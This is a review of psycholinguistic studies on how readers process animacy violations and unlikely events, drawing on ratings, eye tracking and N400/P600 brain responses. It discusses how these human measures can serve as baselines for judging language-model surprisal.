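# Animacy Violations and Semantic Illusions as a Human Baseline for Language-Model Plausibility Judgements

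## Impossible, unlikely and plausible sentences, and how responses to them are measured

An animacy violation is a sentence that puts a lifeless thing in a role that only a living being can fill, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". English speakers reject such sentences more firmly than sentences about events that are merely odd, such as a boy tutoring a nanny. Psycholinguists have used this contrast for decades to study what readers know about words and events and how quickly they use that knowledge. More recently, researchers have given the same sentences to language models. If people distinguish impossible events from unlikely ones, a model with a sound grasp of events should too, so human responses serve as the standard. But researchers measure several human responses, and a model can match one and not another. A reader's considered judgement of a sentence can differ from the same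 reader's electrical brain response less than half a second after the decisive word.

### One sentence, five endings

The sentence "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …" has five versions, ending in doctor, patient, guest, medication or stamp. Paczynski and Kuperberg (2012) introduced this design in *Multiple influences of semantic memory on sentence processing*, for which they wrote 120 such sets. Vega-Mendoza, Pickering and Nieuwland (2021) reworked those sets and added new ones in *Concurrent use of animacy and event-knowledge during comprehension*. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) gave the resulting sentences to 35 language models.

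| Last word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the context? | Relatedness score | Plausibility rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes | 0.23 | 6.7 |
| patient | yes | no | yes | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| guest | yes | no | no | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| medication | no | no | yes | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| stamp | no | no | no | 0.04 | 1.0 |

Vega-Mendoza and colleagues averaged the scores and ratings for each type of ending over all 155 of their sets, so the averages describe words like "guest" and "stamp" in general, not the cure sentence alone.

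Possibility is a yes-or-no judgement of whether the event a sentence literally describes could happen at all. A guest could discover a cure, but a stamp could not. Typicality is a matter of degree. It is how likely the event is, and a doctor is more likely than a guest to discover a cure. Semantic relatedness is only how closely a word is related to the words around it. "Medication" is related to cures and diseases whether or not the sentence makes sense.

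Paczynski and Kuperberg measured relatedness with latent semantic analysis, which represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, based on how words occur together in a large collection of text. The score for two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is near 0 for unrelated words and rises towards 1 as the contexts they appear in become more alike. For a whole sentence, Paczynski and Kuperberg averaged the scores between the last noun and each content word before it. The method ignores word order, so it rates "the chef cooked the pasta" and "the pasta cooked the chef" as equally related to kitchens. This makes it useful for measuring relatedness separately from whether a sentence makes sense.

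Possibility, typicality and relatedness, each treated as a yes-or-no property, give eight combinations, but the design uses five. Two are ruled out because an impossible event cannot be typical. The third missing combination is a typical event described with an unrelated word, which is hard to find because the usual participants in an event are nearly always related to it. The three properties therefore usually occur together in ordinary text, and a reader or a program could judge most sentences correctly using any one of them. The comparison between "guest" and "medication" is informative because "guest" makes the event possible, while "medication" is more closely related to it.

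In that comparison, raters scored the guest higher, though only by 1.7 to 1.3. The large drop in ratings was between the doctor and all the other subjects. Raters also scored the medication slightly higher than the stamp, although neither can discover anything, so relatedness slightly affects even considered ratings.

Papers use "impossible" in two senses. In an example from Glenberg and Robertson (2000), which Michaelov and colleagues use to open their paper, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Leaves are odd but would work. Water would run out of the sweater, though filling a sweater with water involves no animacy violation. Some authors use "impossible" only for breaches of physical law like this one and call the laptop that buys a teacher "inconceivable". From here on, an impossible sentence is one whose literal event cannot happen,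 usually because of an animacy violation, and cases like the water-filled sweater are called "physically impossible". The definition specifies the literal event because "by" can also mean "next to", so a bass strummed by the drum could be one that somebody strummed beside it. Paczynski and Kuperberg collected ratings partly to check that readers took the drum to be doing the strumming.

### Why a stamp cannot discover anything

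A selectional restriction is a requirement that a verb places on its arguments, the people and things that take part in what the verb describes. "Discover" requires an animate discoverer. "Penalise" requires an animate object, which is why "the farmer penalised the meadow" sounds wrong. Other verbs require an inanimate object, so one can knit a scarf but not an employee. Animacy, the difference between living, sentient beings and everything else, is the restriction experimenters test most often, and Wang and Kuperberg (2020) regard the distinction as fundamental to human thought and to the structure of language.

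Linguists have disagreed since the 1960s about what kind of knowledge such a restriction is. In *Structure of a Semantic Theory* (1963), Katz and Fodor placed it in a speaker's mental dictionary. Each entry lists a word's senses, the markers that make up each sense, such as (Human) or (Male), and the markers a neighbouring word must have for the sense to apply. For example, the old sense of "honest", "chaste", applies only to a noun marked both (Human) and (Female). A sentence is anomalous when the rest of it rules out every sense of one of its words. "Discovered by the stamp" would be anomalous because no sense of "stamp" has the marker that "discover" requires. Katz and Fodor kept the restriction in the dictionary because, they argued, nobody could systematise everything that speakers know about the world, so a workable theory of meaning had to separate knowledge of the language from knowledge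 of the facts.

Noam Chomsky went further in 1965 by moving the restriction into the grammar, which made "Sincerity admires the boy" ungrammatical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* lays out the argument for this, which is that grammar needs the animate/inanimate distinction anyway to explain why English allows "the boy who" and "the book which" but not "the book who". It also lays out strong replies. Hebrew has a verb for picking grapes and no other fruit, so a grammar would need a feature for grapes to rule out using that verb for dates. "John dreamt that the number two is green" is a perfectly good sentence, but a jumble such as "rides boy the on" is still ungrammatical in a dream report. And "That is green" is fine or absurd depending on what the speaker points at, which does not affect whether a sentence is grammatical. Most linguists now hold that such sentences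 are grammatical but meaningless.

A more basic objection is that there may be no separate rule. Knowing that stamps do not discover cures looks much like knowing that dinner guests seldom do, only coarser. Ray Jackendoff and Jeffrey Elman have both questioned the distinction between word knowledge and world knowledge. Paczynski and Kuperberg take an intermediate position. For them, animacy restrictions are by definition part of what we know about events, but the two kinds of knowledge are at least partly distinct, because a sentence can violate one and respect the other. For example, a sentence about a guitarist who slept in front of the crowd violates our knowledge of concerts, but "slept" still has the animate subject it requires.

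Experiments can help show whether animacy is a separate rule. If it is, readers may check it before they consult anything else, and a violation may produce a response different in kind from the response to an unlikely event. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues favour the rival account, that readers use every sort of information as soon as they have it. On this account plausibility is a single scale, and animacy violations disturb readers more only because impossible events are at the bottom of it.

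### The human measures

A plausibility rating is the simplest measure to collect. Paczynski and Kuperberg showed 20 students the sentences up to the last noun and asked them to rate, going with their first instincts, how likely the event was to occur in the real world, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). Such a rating measures how plausible the reader finds the event as a whole, but not how or when the reader reached that judgement. The result can also depend on the response format. When Vega-Mendoza and colleagues replaced the scale with two buttons, plausible and implausible, people called the guest type implausible 91% of the time and the medication type 93%. That gap was too small to count as a real difference, though the same sentences had differed on the seven-point scale.

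Cloze probability, which Taylor introduced in 1953, measures how strongly people expect a word. Experimenters give people the beginning of a sentence and ask them to continue it. If 40 people in 100 write "doctor", the cloze probability of "doctor" is 0.40. The measure works well for words that people offer, but hardly anyone will offer "guest" or "stamp". Both score about zero, so their scores don't show which is unlikely and which is impossible.

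Eye tracking also shows when a reader has difficulty. A camera records how long the eyes rest on each word and whether they jump back to an earlier one. Rayner, Warren and colleagues (2004), in *The Effect of Plausibility on Eye Movements in Reading*, used sentences about someone doing something with an implement, in which one noun made the event likely, unlikely or anomalous. The anomalous noun disrupted reading immediately, but the unlikely one did not have this immediate effect. People can read more or less as they would at home, but the cause of a long pause can be unclear because long, rare and senseless words all slow the eyes.

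Brain potentials also show when a response occurs, and there is more than one kind. Electrodes on the scalp record voltage while a sentence appears on a screen one word at a time, at about two words a second in the studies with the five endings. The response to a single word is too faint to distinguish from other brain activity, so researchers average the recordings from many sentences of the same type, aligned to the moment the critical word appears. This average is called an event-related potential.

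The N400 is a negative shift in this average about 400 milliseconds after the word. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard described it in 1980. Their readers saw "He spread the warm bread with" followed by "butter" or "socks", and "socks" produced the larger shift (Naumann and Petersen, 2021, *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400*). Four years later, Kutas and Hillyard showed that a word can produce a larger N400 even when the sentence makes sense. The word "dog" in "Don't touch the wet dog" produced a larger N400 than "paint" in "Don't touch the wet paint". "Dog" satisfies every restriction that "touch" and "wet" impose, but people expect "paint".

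The N400 grows as a word fits its context less well, and in some studies its size correlates with cloze probability at 0.8 or higher. But words with the same cloze probability can produce different N400s. After a passage about making a hotel look like a tropical resort, people expect rows of palms along the driveway. "Pines" and "tulips" have the same very low cloze probability, yet "pines" produces a smaller N400, presumably because pines, like palms, are trees. Naumann and Petersen list three quantities that researchers have linked to the N400: predictability, similarity of meaning and plausibility. Researchers have not agreed on how these combine, or on whether the N400 reflects retrieving a word's meaning or fitting that meaning into the sentence. A small N400 is therefore not enough to show that a sentence is plausible, because the word may only be on topic.

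The P600 is a positive shift that starts around 600 milliseconds after the word. Researchers first observed it after grammatical errors and interpreted it as a sign of a second attempt to fit the word into the sentence. Later experiments also found it after some well-formed sentences with impossible meanings, such as one in which the eggs at breakfast would eat. It looks like the better candidate for a response to impossibility itself, and the experiments with the five-ending design tried to determine whether it is. The P600 is larger when people have to judge each sentence than when they only read. Because the N400 and the P600 have opposite signs and can overlap in time, a P600 that starts early can also cancel part of an N400, making a word seem easier to process than it was.

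### The model's score and the comparison

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Surprisal turns that probability into a measure of how unexpected the word is:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" a model gives "doctor" a probability of 1/4, "medication" 1/1,024 and "guest" 1/4,096. The surprisals are 2, 10 and 12 bits. Surprisal is the language-model counterpart to cloze probability, but it can still distinguish between words so unlikely that none of a hundred human volunteers would supply them. The surprisals of all the words in a sentence add up to the negative of the sentence's log probability. The five cure sentences are identical until their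 last noun, so the noun with the lowest surprisal gives the most probable sentence, leaving aside the full stop. Scoring is less simple when sentences differ in more places.

A human baseline for a model therefore has four parts: a set of sentences, a human measure, a model score, and a rule for comparing the model score with the human measure. In the study by Michaelov and colleagues, the sentences are minimal pairs (pairs of sentences that differ by one word), with 154 English pairs for each comparison. The model score is the probability of the sentence. Under the rule, the model counts as correct when it gives the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The invented model above would pass on "doctor" against "medication" and fail on "guest" against "medication" by two bits, but this rule ignores the size of the margin. Other rules use the margin, for instance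 by correlating surprisal with ratings across many sentences.

Comparisons between models and people can easily leave the human measure unstated. For these pairs, the measure is the label "possible" or "impossible", which the experimenters assigned and the ratings support. A different measure can credit a model for different behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment by Metusalem and colleagues (2012) in which a visitor to an art museum says "I finally got in after waiting in a long …". The sensible word is "line". "Painting" and "toothbrush" are both impossible, and people asked to continue the sentence are equally unlikely to offer either, but "painting" produces a smaller N400. Language models also give "painting" a higher probability than "toothbrush". This follows the same pattern as the human N400, but it distinguishes between two sentences that are both impossible.

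## Eye movements: whether readers notice the impossible sooner than the unlikely

Rayner and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found that an anomalous noun caused trouble sooner than an unlikely one. One of the plausible sentences was "John used a knife to chop the large carrots for dinner". In the unlikely version John chopped the carrots with an axe, and in the anomalous version he used a pump to inflate them. Axes are for chopping and people do chop carrots, so the axe sentence seems odd only when a reader considers the axe, the chopping and the carrots together. In the pump sentence, "inflate" and "carrots" are enough to create the anomaly. The word "carrots" and everything after it are the same in every version, so the word's length or rarity cannot explain any difference in reading time.

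### What each measure indicates

A fixation is a pause of the eyes, typically about a quarter of a second long, and a regression is a jump back to earlier text. Researchers add up fixation times in several ways to tell early reading difficulty from late difficulty.

- First fixation duration is the length of the first rest on a word, whether or not the reader looks at the word again before moving on. It reflects the initial encounter.
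- Gaze duration adds together all the fixations on the word before the eyes leave it.
- Go-past time, also called regression path duration, runs from the first landing on the word until the eyes move beyond it to the right. It includes any time the reader spends rereading earlier parts of the sentence, so it rises when someone recognises the word but can't make it fit.
- Total reading time also counts later returns to the word.

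Rayner and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 36 students. Each student read 30 experimental sentences (ten of each type) mixed with 90 others. The table gives the average times in milliseconds.

| Measure | Knife, chop | Axe, chop | Pump, inflate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation on "carrots" | 262 | 261 | 268 |
| Gaze duration on "carrots" | 286 | 289 | 306 |
| Go-past time on "carrots" | 297 | 310 | 332 |
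| Total time on "carrots" | 297 | 312 | 390 |
| Go-past time on "for dinner" | 325 | 362 | 493 |
| Chance of looking back from "for dinner" | 3% | 6% | 23% |

The first fixations did not differ reliably. Gaze duration on "carrots" was 20 milliseconds longer in the sentence about inflating carrots than in the knife sentence, because readers were more likely to fixate the word a second time before moving on. The axe sentence showed no effect in gaze duration. Its go-past time on "carrots" was 13 milliseconds longer, which was not statistically significant, and a clear effect appeared only at "for dinner". So readers registered the unlikely event about a word later than the anomalous one, and it slowed them much less. The unlikely event added 37 milliseconds to go-past time on "for dinner", while the anomalous one added 168.

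Murray (1998) had put the effect earlier still, concluding that readers could detect a bad word before their eyes reached it. He compared sentences such as "The savages smacked the child" with "The uranium smacked the child", an animacy violation. Rayner and colleagues found a small effect of the same kind. When readers' eyes were on the last three letters before "carrots", fixations averaged 261 milliseconds in the pump sentences and about 236 in the other two. They attributed this mostly to eye movements that were aimed at "carrots" but fell short, so that readers were already processing the word. They also questioned Murray's sentences, because their raters found bishops stacking bricks as acceptable as hunters stacking bricks, although only the bishops were meant to be implausible.

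### Whether severity or the broken restriction causes the early cost

The carrot sentences don't settle what caused the early effect. Twelve other students had rated them from 1 (highly unlikely in the real world) to 5 (normal), averaging 4.8 for the knife, 2.9 for the axe and 1.4 for the pump. Inflating carrots breaks a selectional restriction, but it is also by far the least plausible event. Rayner and colleagues suggested that the severity of a violation determines how early it affects reading, which would also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Ni and colleagues (1998) found no reliable slowdown until the end of sentences about cats that won't usually bake the food, whereas Braze and colleagues (2002) found one almost immediately in sentences about a wall that will surely bite. The biting wall is the more severe violation, but it is also the only one of the two that puts a lifeless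 thing where the verb requires an animal, so a special role for selectional restrictions would explain the disagreement just as well.

Tessa Warren and Kerry McConnell set out to separate the two explanations in 2007. In their plausible sentences, a man used a strainer to drain the thin spaghetti. In the unlikely ones, he used a blow-dryer to dry it, and in the impossible ones, he used a photo to blackmail it. The last is an animacy violation because "blackmail" needs a person as its object. According to The American Scholar, a separate group of undergraduates had rated the unlikely and impossible sentences as equally implausible. If only severity mattered, both types should have disrupted reading at the same moment and to the same degree.

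Readers noticed the impossible sooner than the unlikely in an eye-tracking study by Warren and McConnell, described in *Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs* (Vela-Candelas, Català and Demestre, 2022). First fixations on "spaghetti" were longer when the sentence described someone blackmailing it, which is impossible because only people can be blackmailed. When the sentence described someone using a blow-dryer on it, which is possible but unlikely, the slowdown came somewhat later. The blackmail sentences also slowed readers more in later fixation times, but readers looked back about as much in both kinds of sentence. Looking back may therefore depend on how implausible the whole event is, while the time spent on a word may also depend on whether the verb's restriction is broken. Warren and McConnell concluded that readers have privileged access to a verb's restrictions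 compared with other kinds of knowledge.

Although the sentences were rated equally implausible, a man could dry spaghetti with a blow-dryer, but nobody can blackmail spaghetti. Readers might have been reacting only to the impossibility of the event, with no separate effect of the verb's restriction on its object.

Warren, Milburn, Patson and Dickey closed most of that gap in *Comprehending the impossible* (2015). They wrote 30 sets of sentences like "The hamster explored a backpack", with versions in which the hamster lifted or entertained the backpack. The verb "lift" accepts an animate subject and a solid object, but a hamster isn't strong enough to lift a backpack. In this report's terms, lifting the backpack is physically impossible and entertaining it is an animacy violation. Raters scored how possible the events were, and the scores for these two kinds of sentence did not differ significantly.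 Chersoni, Torrens Urrutia and colleagues (2018), who reused the sentences in *Modeling Violations of Selectional Restrictions with Distributional Semantics*, report that sentences that violated a verb's restrictions, such as the one with the entertained backpack, still disrupted reading for longer than the other two types.

This control holds possibility constant and changes the kind of knowledge that rules the event out. If impossibility alone caused the disruption, the lifted backpack should have disrupted reading as much as the entertained one. The control is imperfect, though, because a nonsignificant difference in ratings doesn't prove that the two sets match, particularly near the bottom of a scale, where scores have little room to differ. The sentences also differ in how much a reader has to combine. A reader can reject "entertained a backpack" from the phrase alone, but has to remember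 that the subject is a hamster to reject "lifted a backpack". Similarly, in the carrot and spaghetti sentences, two words are enough to reveal the problem in the pump and blackmail versions, while the axe and blow-dryer versions require three. Some of the early disruption could therefore come from readers needing to combine fewer words to find the problem.

The early effect also doesn't always appear. In *The Influence of Visual Uncertainty on Word Surprisal and Processing Effort*, readers spent longer in total on the noun in "spill the book" than in "spill the ice cream" (roughly 520 versus 440 milliseconds, converted from log averages). First-pass times did not differ, even though a book can't normally be spilled. A Chinese experiment, *Immediate integration of semantic selectional restrictions of Chinese social hierarchical verbs*, used verbs that restrict the relative social rank of the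 people involved. Violations led to shorter first fixations on the last noun, followed by longer regression paths and total times. The 32 readers had to judge the plausibility of every sentence, which may have encouraged them to hurry on or go back and check. So a broken restriction reliably makes reading harder at some point, but it doesn't lengthen the first fixation as reliably.

### Evidence that event knowledge also acts early

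Warren and McConnell's conclusion implies that readers use their knowledge of events slightly later than their knowledge of verbs. Matsuki and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Event-Based Plausibility Immediately Influences On-Line Language Comprehension*, using sentences that break none of the verb's restrictions. For example, Donna used either shampoo or a hose to wash either her filthy hair or her filthy car. All four combinations are possible, since a car can be washed with shampoo, but only shampoo with hair and a hose with a car are typical.

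Matsuki and colleagues' first experiment used self-paced reading, in which people press a button to bring up each successive piece of the sentence. Readers were faster on "hair" when it followed "shampoo" than when it followed "hose". A second experiment ruled out the simpler explanation that "shampoo" brings "hair" to mind whatever the verb. The third experiment mattered most because it used eye tracking, whereas self-paced reading slows people down and so might give slow-acting knowledge time to affect the results. First fixations and gaze durations were both shorter for the typical combinations. The researchers concluded that selectional restrictions are best thought of as knowledge about events, with no separate place in the dictionary or grammar.

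This seems to contradict the axe and carrots result, where event knowledge had no early effect, but the two may be compatible. After "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy", most people would expect "hair", and readers spend less time on words they expect. An early difference between "hair" after "shampoo" and "hair" after "hose" may therefore be a benefit for the expected word, with no early penalty for the odd one. Frisson and colleagues tried to separate the benefit from the penalty in *Co‐Registered Eye‐Movements and Brain Potentials Reveal Multiple Effects of Context*. When a priest wondered how to get more people to come to the church, readers spent less time on the expected word "church". When "garden" appeared instead, they spent no more time on it than in a sentence that led them to expect no particular word.

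In a self-paced reading study summarised in *Explaining away the impossible*, Haeuser and Kray compared implausible words with plausible words that were equally unexpected. Reading times differed only on the next segment of the sentence. If this is generally true, readers use event knowledge early to anticipate what comes next, but notice somewhat later that an event is odd. Matsuki and colleagues would still be right about how quickly people combine "shampoo" and "wash", but their experiment can't show that readers detect an unlikely event as fast as they detect a broken restriction.

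Vela-Candelas and colleagues ran a version in Spanish, with 40 readers and 32 sets of sentences in which a journalist or a terrorist either interviewed or kidnapped someone. First-pass times on the verb were almost the same for typical and atypical pairings, at 342 and 351 milliseconds. Readers spent longer on the atypical ones in regression path duration (528 against 508) and total time (778 against 671). The researchers take this as evidence that people use world knowledge rapidly, since the effect arises before the eyes move past the verb. But they had said in advance that a rapid effect should appear in early measures, and first-pass time is the earliest one they reported, so their result fits the delayed account at least as well.

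Older evidence from listening suggests that responses slow gradually as sentences become less acceptable, with no special jump when a verb's selectional restriction is broken. Marslen-Wilson, Brown and Tyler (1988) asked people to listen for a particular word, such as "hole", and timed their responses. According to a teaching page called *Word monitoring*, the averages were 241 milliseconds after "The bears were digging a", 268 after "drawing", 291 after "playing" and 320 after "crouching". Drawing a hole is merely odd, playing one breaks a selectional restriction, and "crouching" can't take an object at all. The three increases are similar, at 27, 23 and 29 milliseconds, though a single response time per sentence can't show whether one kind of trouble began before another.

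### Looking at the cake before hearing it

In the visual-world method, researchers play people a sentence and track where they look in a picture of several objects. Altmann and Kamide (1999) used a picture of a boy, a cake and some other things, of which only the cake was edible. People who heard "The boy will eat the" looked at the cake sooner than people who heard "The boy will move the", and did so before hearing the last word. They had used the verb's restriction on its object to predict what was coming.

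Milburn, Warren and Dickey (2016), listed among Warren's publications as *World knowledge affects prediction as quickly as selectional restrictions do*, used the method to compare the two kinds of prediction and found that world knowledge guided people's looks just as quickly. Their 2014 conference poster had gone further, reporting that information specific to the verb did not help prediction beyond what event knowledge already provided. Warren has therefore co-authored some of the best evidence that breaking a restriction causes a special difficulty, and some of the best evidence that restrictions are no faster to use than world knowledge.

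A known weakness of the method is that a display usually holds only a few objects, so a listener can choose the best candidate on the screen, which is easier than predicting a word without a set of options. The review *Prediction in reading* also questions whether such looks reflect linguistic or visual information. People choosing among a few pictures may draw on event knowledge sooner than they would when reading print alone.

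### How both results can be true

Apart from that weakness, the two methods measure different things. Looks at the cake show how soon people can use knowledge to narrow down what is coming, while fixations on "spaghetti" show how much trouble the word causes when it doesn't fit. Someone might retrieve both kinds of knowledge equally fast and still spend longer on "spaghetti" as the object of "blackmail" than on a merely unlikely word, because the sentence has no ordinary interpretation.

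Warren and her colleagues proposed in 2015 that a selectional restriction is a coarse feature that people abstract from the many events they remember. All the blackmail victims people have heard of were people, so readers come to expect a person as the object of "blackmail". Readers may notice a clash with such a general feature before they have worked out the details of a particular event, which would explain the early disruption to reading. The later disruption would arise because such a basic clash makes it hard to build any coherent picture of what happened. This account needs no separate rule in the mental dictionary, so it is consistent with Matsuki and colleagues' view of where restrictions come from, but it still predicts that violations of them will stand out. The eye-movement data do not distinguish this account from one in which readers check a separate rule first. The evidence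 on whether readers process animacy before everything else comes largely from brain recordings, such as those of Paczynski and Kuperberg.

A language-model test can use the finding that a word that breaks a restriction usually slows readers more, and often sooner, than one that makes an event unlikely. Surprisal can be compared with the size of the slowdown but not its timing, because a model gives each word only one surprisal value. The pattern of slowdown also depends on the reading measure. Gaze duration on "carrots" is level in the knife and axe sentences and longer only in the pump sentence, whereas go-past time on "for dinner" rises from knife to axe to pump. A model whose surprisal at "carrots" rose steadily across the three sentences would match the go-past pattern but not the gaze-duration pattern. A test that uses reading times only from the critical word will also leave out most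 of the slowdown, since the largest delay in those sentences came on the words that followed.

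## Brain responses to animacy violations and to unlikely events

Reading times don't settle whether readers check a word's animacy before they use anything else they know. Paczynski and Kuperberg tested this in 2012 with the N400 and concluded that readers do check animacy first. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues repeated the experiment with some changes and concluded that they don't. The disagreement matters for comparing a language model with the N400, because the same five endings ranked differently in the two experiments.

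### Using relatedness to find out what readers check first

Paczynski and Kuperberg built their test on the smaller N400 that a senseless word produces when it is on topic, as "patient" and "medication" are in the cure sentence. If readers check animacy first and give up on a word that fails, being on topic should help "patient" but not "medication". If readers use everything they know at once, it should help both. (In what follows, these words stand for all the words of their type, not only the ones in the cure sentence.)

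Twenty native English speakers saw each of the 120 contexts twice, with a different ending each time, which gave 48 sentences of each type. They also read another 144 plausible sentences, so that half of all the sentences made sense and readers would not expect nonsense. After each sentence, they pressed a button to say whether it made sense, with instructions to answer no if anything seemed odd. Paczynski and Kuperberg analysed only the sentences where the reader's answer matched their own label, about 90% of the total. They measured the N400 as the average voltage from 300 to 500 milliseconds after the critical noun, and the P600 as the average from 700 to 900 milliseconds.

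"Patient" produced almost the same N400 as "doctor", while "guest", "medication" and "stamp" all produced clearly larger ones. Being on topic nearly eliminated the extra response to an unlikely person but did not reduce the response to a lifeless thing. This is a statistical interaction, meaning that the size of one effect depends on another factor. Paczynski and Kuperberg's test statistic for the interaction corresponds to a partial eta squared of about 0.46 at the electrodes towards the sides of the head, which is large. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that an effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside.

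Only the inanimate nouns produced a P600, whether or not they were on topic. By the last word of the sentence, all four kinds of anomaly produced an N400 of about the same size. So readers did register the problem with "patient", but a few words late.

Paczynski and Kuperberg inferred that animacy takes priority, a view that Vega-Mendoza and colleagues call the animacy-first hypothesis. In one version, readers who see "discovered by the" expect only living discoverers, so they rule out "medication" before it appears. In another, readers check animacy when the word arrives, and if they find a lifeless thing in a living role, they don't go on to match its finer meaning with the context. Paczynski and Kuperberg thought one early result favoured prediction. Between 150 and 250 milliseconds, whether a noun was on topic already affected the response to living nouns, but not to lifeless ones.

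They interpreted the P600 as the reader's attempt to make sense of an event after detecting that it was impossible. From the two results together, they argued that an animacy violation isn't necessarily just a more severe kind of unlikely event. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues dispute this conclusion.

### The repeat, with and without a judgement

Vega-Mendoza and colleagues kept the five endings, the word timing and the plausibility judgement, but used more sentences, so nobody read the same context twice. They analysed data from 40 readers, tested in two batches of about 20, and found the same pattern in each.

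The table shows how much larger the N400 was for each ending than for "doctor", in microvolts (millionths of a volt). Paczynski and Kuperberg tabulated significance tests, not voltages, so their column uses words instead of numbers.

| Ending | Paczynski and Kuperberg, judging plausibility | Vega-Mendoza and colleagues, judging plausibility | Vega-Mendoza and colleagues, only reading |
|---|---|---|---|
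| patient | no clear difference | 1.28 | not significant |
| guest | larger | 2.45 | not significant |
| medication | larger | 3.44 | 2.09 |
| stamp | larger | 4.18 | 2.86 |

When readers judged plausibility, every anomalous ending produced a larger N400 than "doctor". Living nouns produced smaller N400s than lifeless ones, by 1.95 microvolts on average (partial eta squared 0.40), and on-topic words produced smaller N400s than off-topic ones, by 0.96 microvolts (partial eta squared 0.18). The two effects were additive, with no significant interaction.

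A nonsignificant interaction could mean that the experiment was too weak to detect one, so Vega-Mendoza and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor. The data were 4.5 times more likely under a model with two separate effects than under one that also had an interaction, which is moderate evidence against the interaction. The raw differences are still slightly closer to Paczynski and Kuperberg's result. Being on topic reduced the N400 by 1.18 microvolts for living nouns and by 0.73 for lifeless ones, and the smaller reduction just missed significance.

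In a second experiment, 17 other people read the same sentences. Instead of judging them, they answered occasional questions unrelated to plausibility, such as whether a boat race took place on a lake. This time only animacy reliably affected the N400, which was 1.55 microvolts more negative for lifeless nouns than for living ones (0.37). The responses to "patient" and "guest" did not differ reliably from the response to "doctor", and whether a noun was on topic made no difference.

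This result could support the special status of animacy, but there is reason for caution about the missing effects. The sample was small, and without judgements the researchers could not remove the sentences that a reader had accepted. In the first experiment, readers had called "patient" sentences plausible 17% of the time, so the second experiment probably included a fair number of unnoticed anomalies.

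### The constraint-based account

Vega-Mendoza and colleagues take these results as support for a constraint-based account, the view that readers use all their knowledge at once and that animacy violations are harder to process only because they are less plausible. Readers who have reached "discovered by the" expect an animate noun, and they are also thinking about medicine because the sentence is about a disease. "Medication" is inanimate but related to medicine, so its N400 falls between those for "guest" and "stamp".

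The researchers accept that animacy had the largest effect in both experiments, but they reply that an effect can be large without coming first. Readers may also have paid extra attention to animacy because it is an obvious yes-or-no property that kept coming up in the sentences.

The ratings partly support this account. The N400 grew as plausibility ratings fell, from "doctor" to "patient" to "stamp", but not in proportion. Between "doctor" and "patient", ratings dropped 4.4 points on the seven-point scale and the N400 grew by 1.28 microvolts. Between "patient" and "stamp", ratings dropped 1.3 points, but the N400 grew by 2.9 microvolts. The mismatch was clearer in Paczynski and Kuperberg, where "patient" sentences were rated 3.9 points less plausible than "doctor" sentences but produced almost the same N400.

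So even researchers who explain the N400 partly by plausibility don't find the two to be proportional. A language model whose surprisal rises steeply from "doctor" to "patient" and then levels off resembles the ratings, while one whose surprisal rises a little at "patient" and much more at the inanimate nouns resembles the N400s that Vega-Mendoza and colleagues recorded.

### Where the 2012 interaction came from

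Paczynski and Kuperberg followed up their interaction by comparing "patient" with "guest", and "medication" with "stamp". They didn't compare "guest" with "stamp", which differ in animacy but are both off topic. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues point out that the N400s for these two words look about the same in the 2012 bar graphs. The whole interaction therefore came from the on-topic words, where "patient" had a small N400 and "medication" a large one. They argue that if animacy were an early filter, "guest" should have had a smaller N400 than "stamp", because "guest" passes the filter.

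The argument is strong against one of Paczynski and Kuperberg's claims, that the N400 to a lifeless noun reflects its mismatch with the verb's restriction, because "guest" has no such mismatch and its N400 was just as large. The argument is weaker against the idea of a filter. If passing the filter only allows a word to benefit from being on topic, "guest" would pass but gain nothing because it is off topic. Its N400 would then be as large as the one to "stamp", which is what the graphs show.

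But the same graphs would fit the opposite order equally well, with readers checking the topic first and animacy helping only the words that pass. An interaction shows that the effects of two kinds of information depend on each other, but not which one readers used first.

Vega-Mendoza and colleagues also suggest a possible reason why "patient" had such a small N400 in 2012. Readers saw each context twice, and the version ending in "doctor" never came before the version ending in "patient". Someone reading the cure sentence for the second time might have expected a medical word for a living being, and "patient" could briefly have seemed to fit. The researchers say the discrepancy is still unexplained, and they put their materials online so that others could repeat the study.

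The results common to both experiments are more useful for testing a model than the interaction on which they differed. In both, "medication" and "stamp" produced a larger N400 than "doctor", and among living nouns, being on topic reduced the N400 when readers judged plausibility. "Medication" did not have a smaller N400 than "guest" in either experiment. The two were about level in 2012, and "guest" had the smaller N400 by about a microvolt in the later experiment. A model that finds "medication" more probable than "guest" is therefore more influenced by relatedness than these readers' N400s were. "Patient" is a poor test of a model's resemblance to the N400, because whether it should differ from "doctor" depends on which experiment is used.

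### Whether readers predict a living thing

Some later evidence bears on the prediction version of the animacy-first hypothesis. Wang and Kuperberg studied verbs such as "caution", which needs a living object, and "unfold", which needs a lifeless one. As Naumann and Petersen describe the reasoning, living things share more features with one another than lifeless things do, so if readers prepare for a living noun after "caution", their brain activity should be more alike from one such sentence to the next than it is after verbs like "unfold". Brain activity showed this pattern before the noun appeared, even when the context did not suggest any particular noun.

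*Predicting coarse-grained semantic features in language comprehension* (Huang, Feng and Qu, 2023) tested whether the similarity came from the meanings of the preceding sentences. It replaced those sentences with a number and a Chinese classifier, a small word that stands between a number and a noun. Some classifiers go only with living things. When people were given only a number and a classifier, their most common continuation made up just 26% of responses, but nearly all the nouns they chose had the right animacy. The brain activity of 25 readers was again more alike after the classifiers for living things, before any noun appeared.

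Readers can therefore prepare for a living thing without expecting a specific word. The prediction version requires this ability, so it becomes more believable. But this doesn't show that readers use animacy sooner than event knowledge, because they could prepare for a living thing and for something medical at the same time.

### Other anomalies with the same N400

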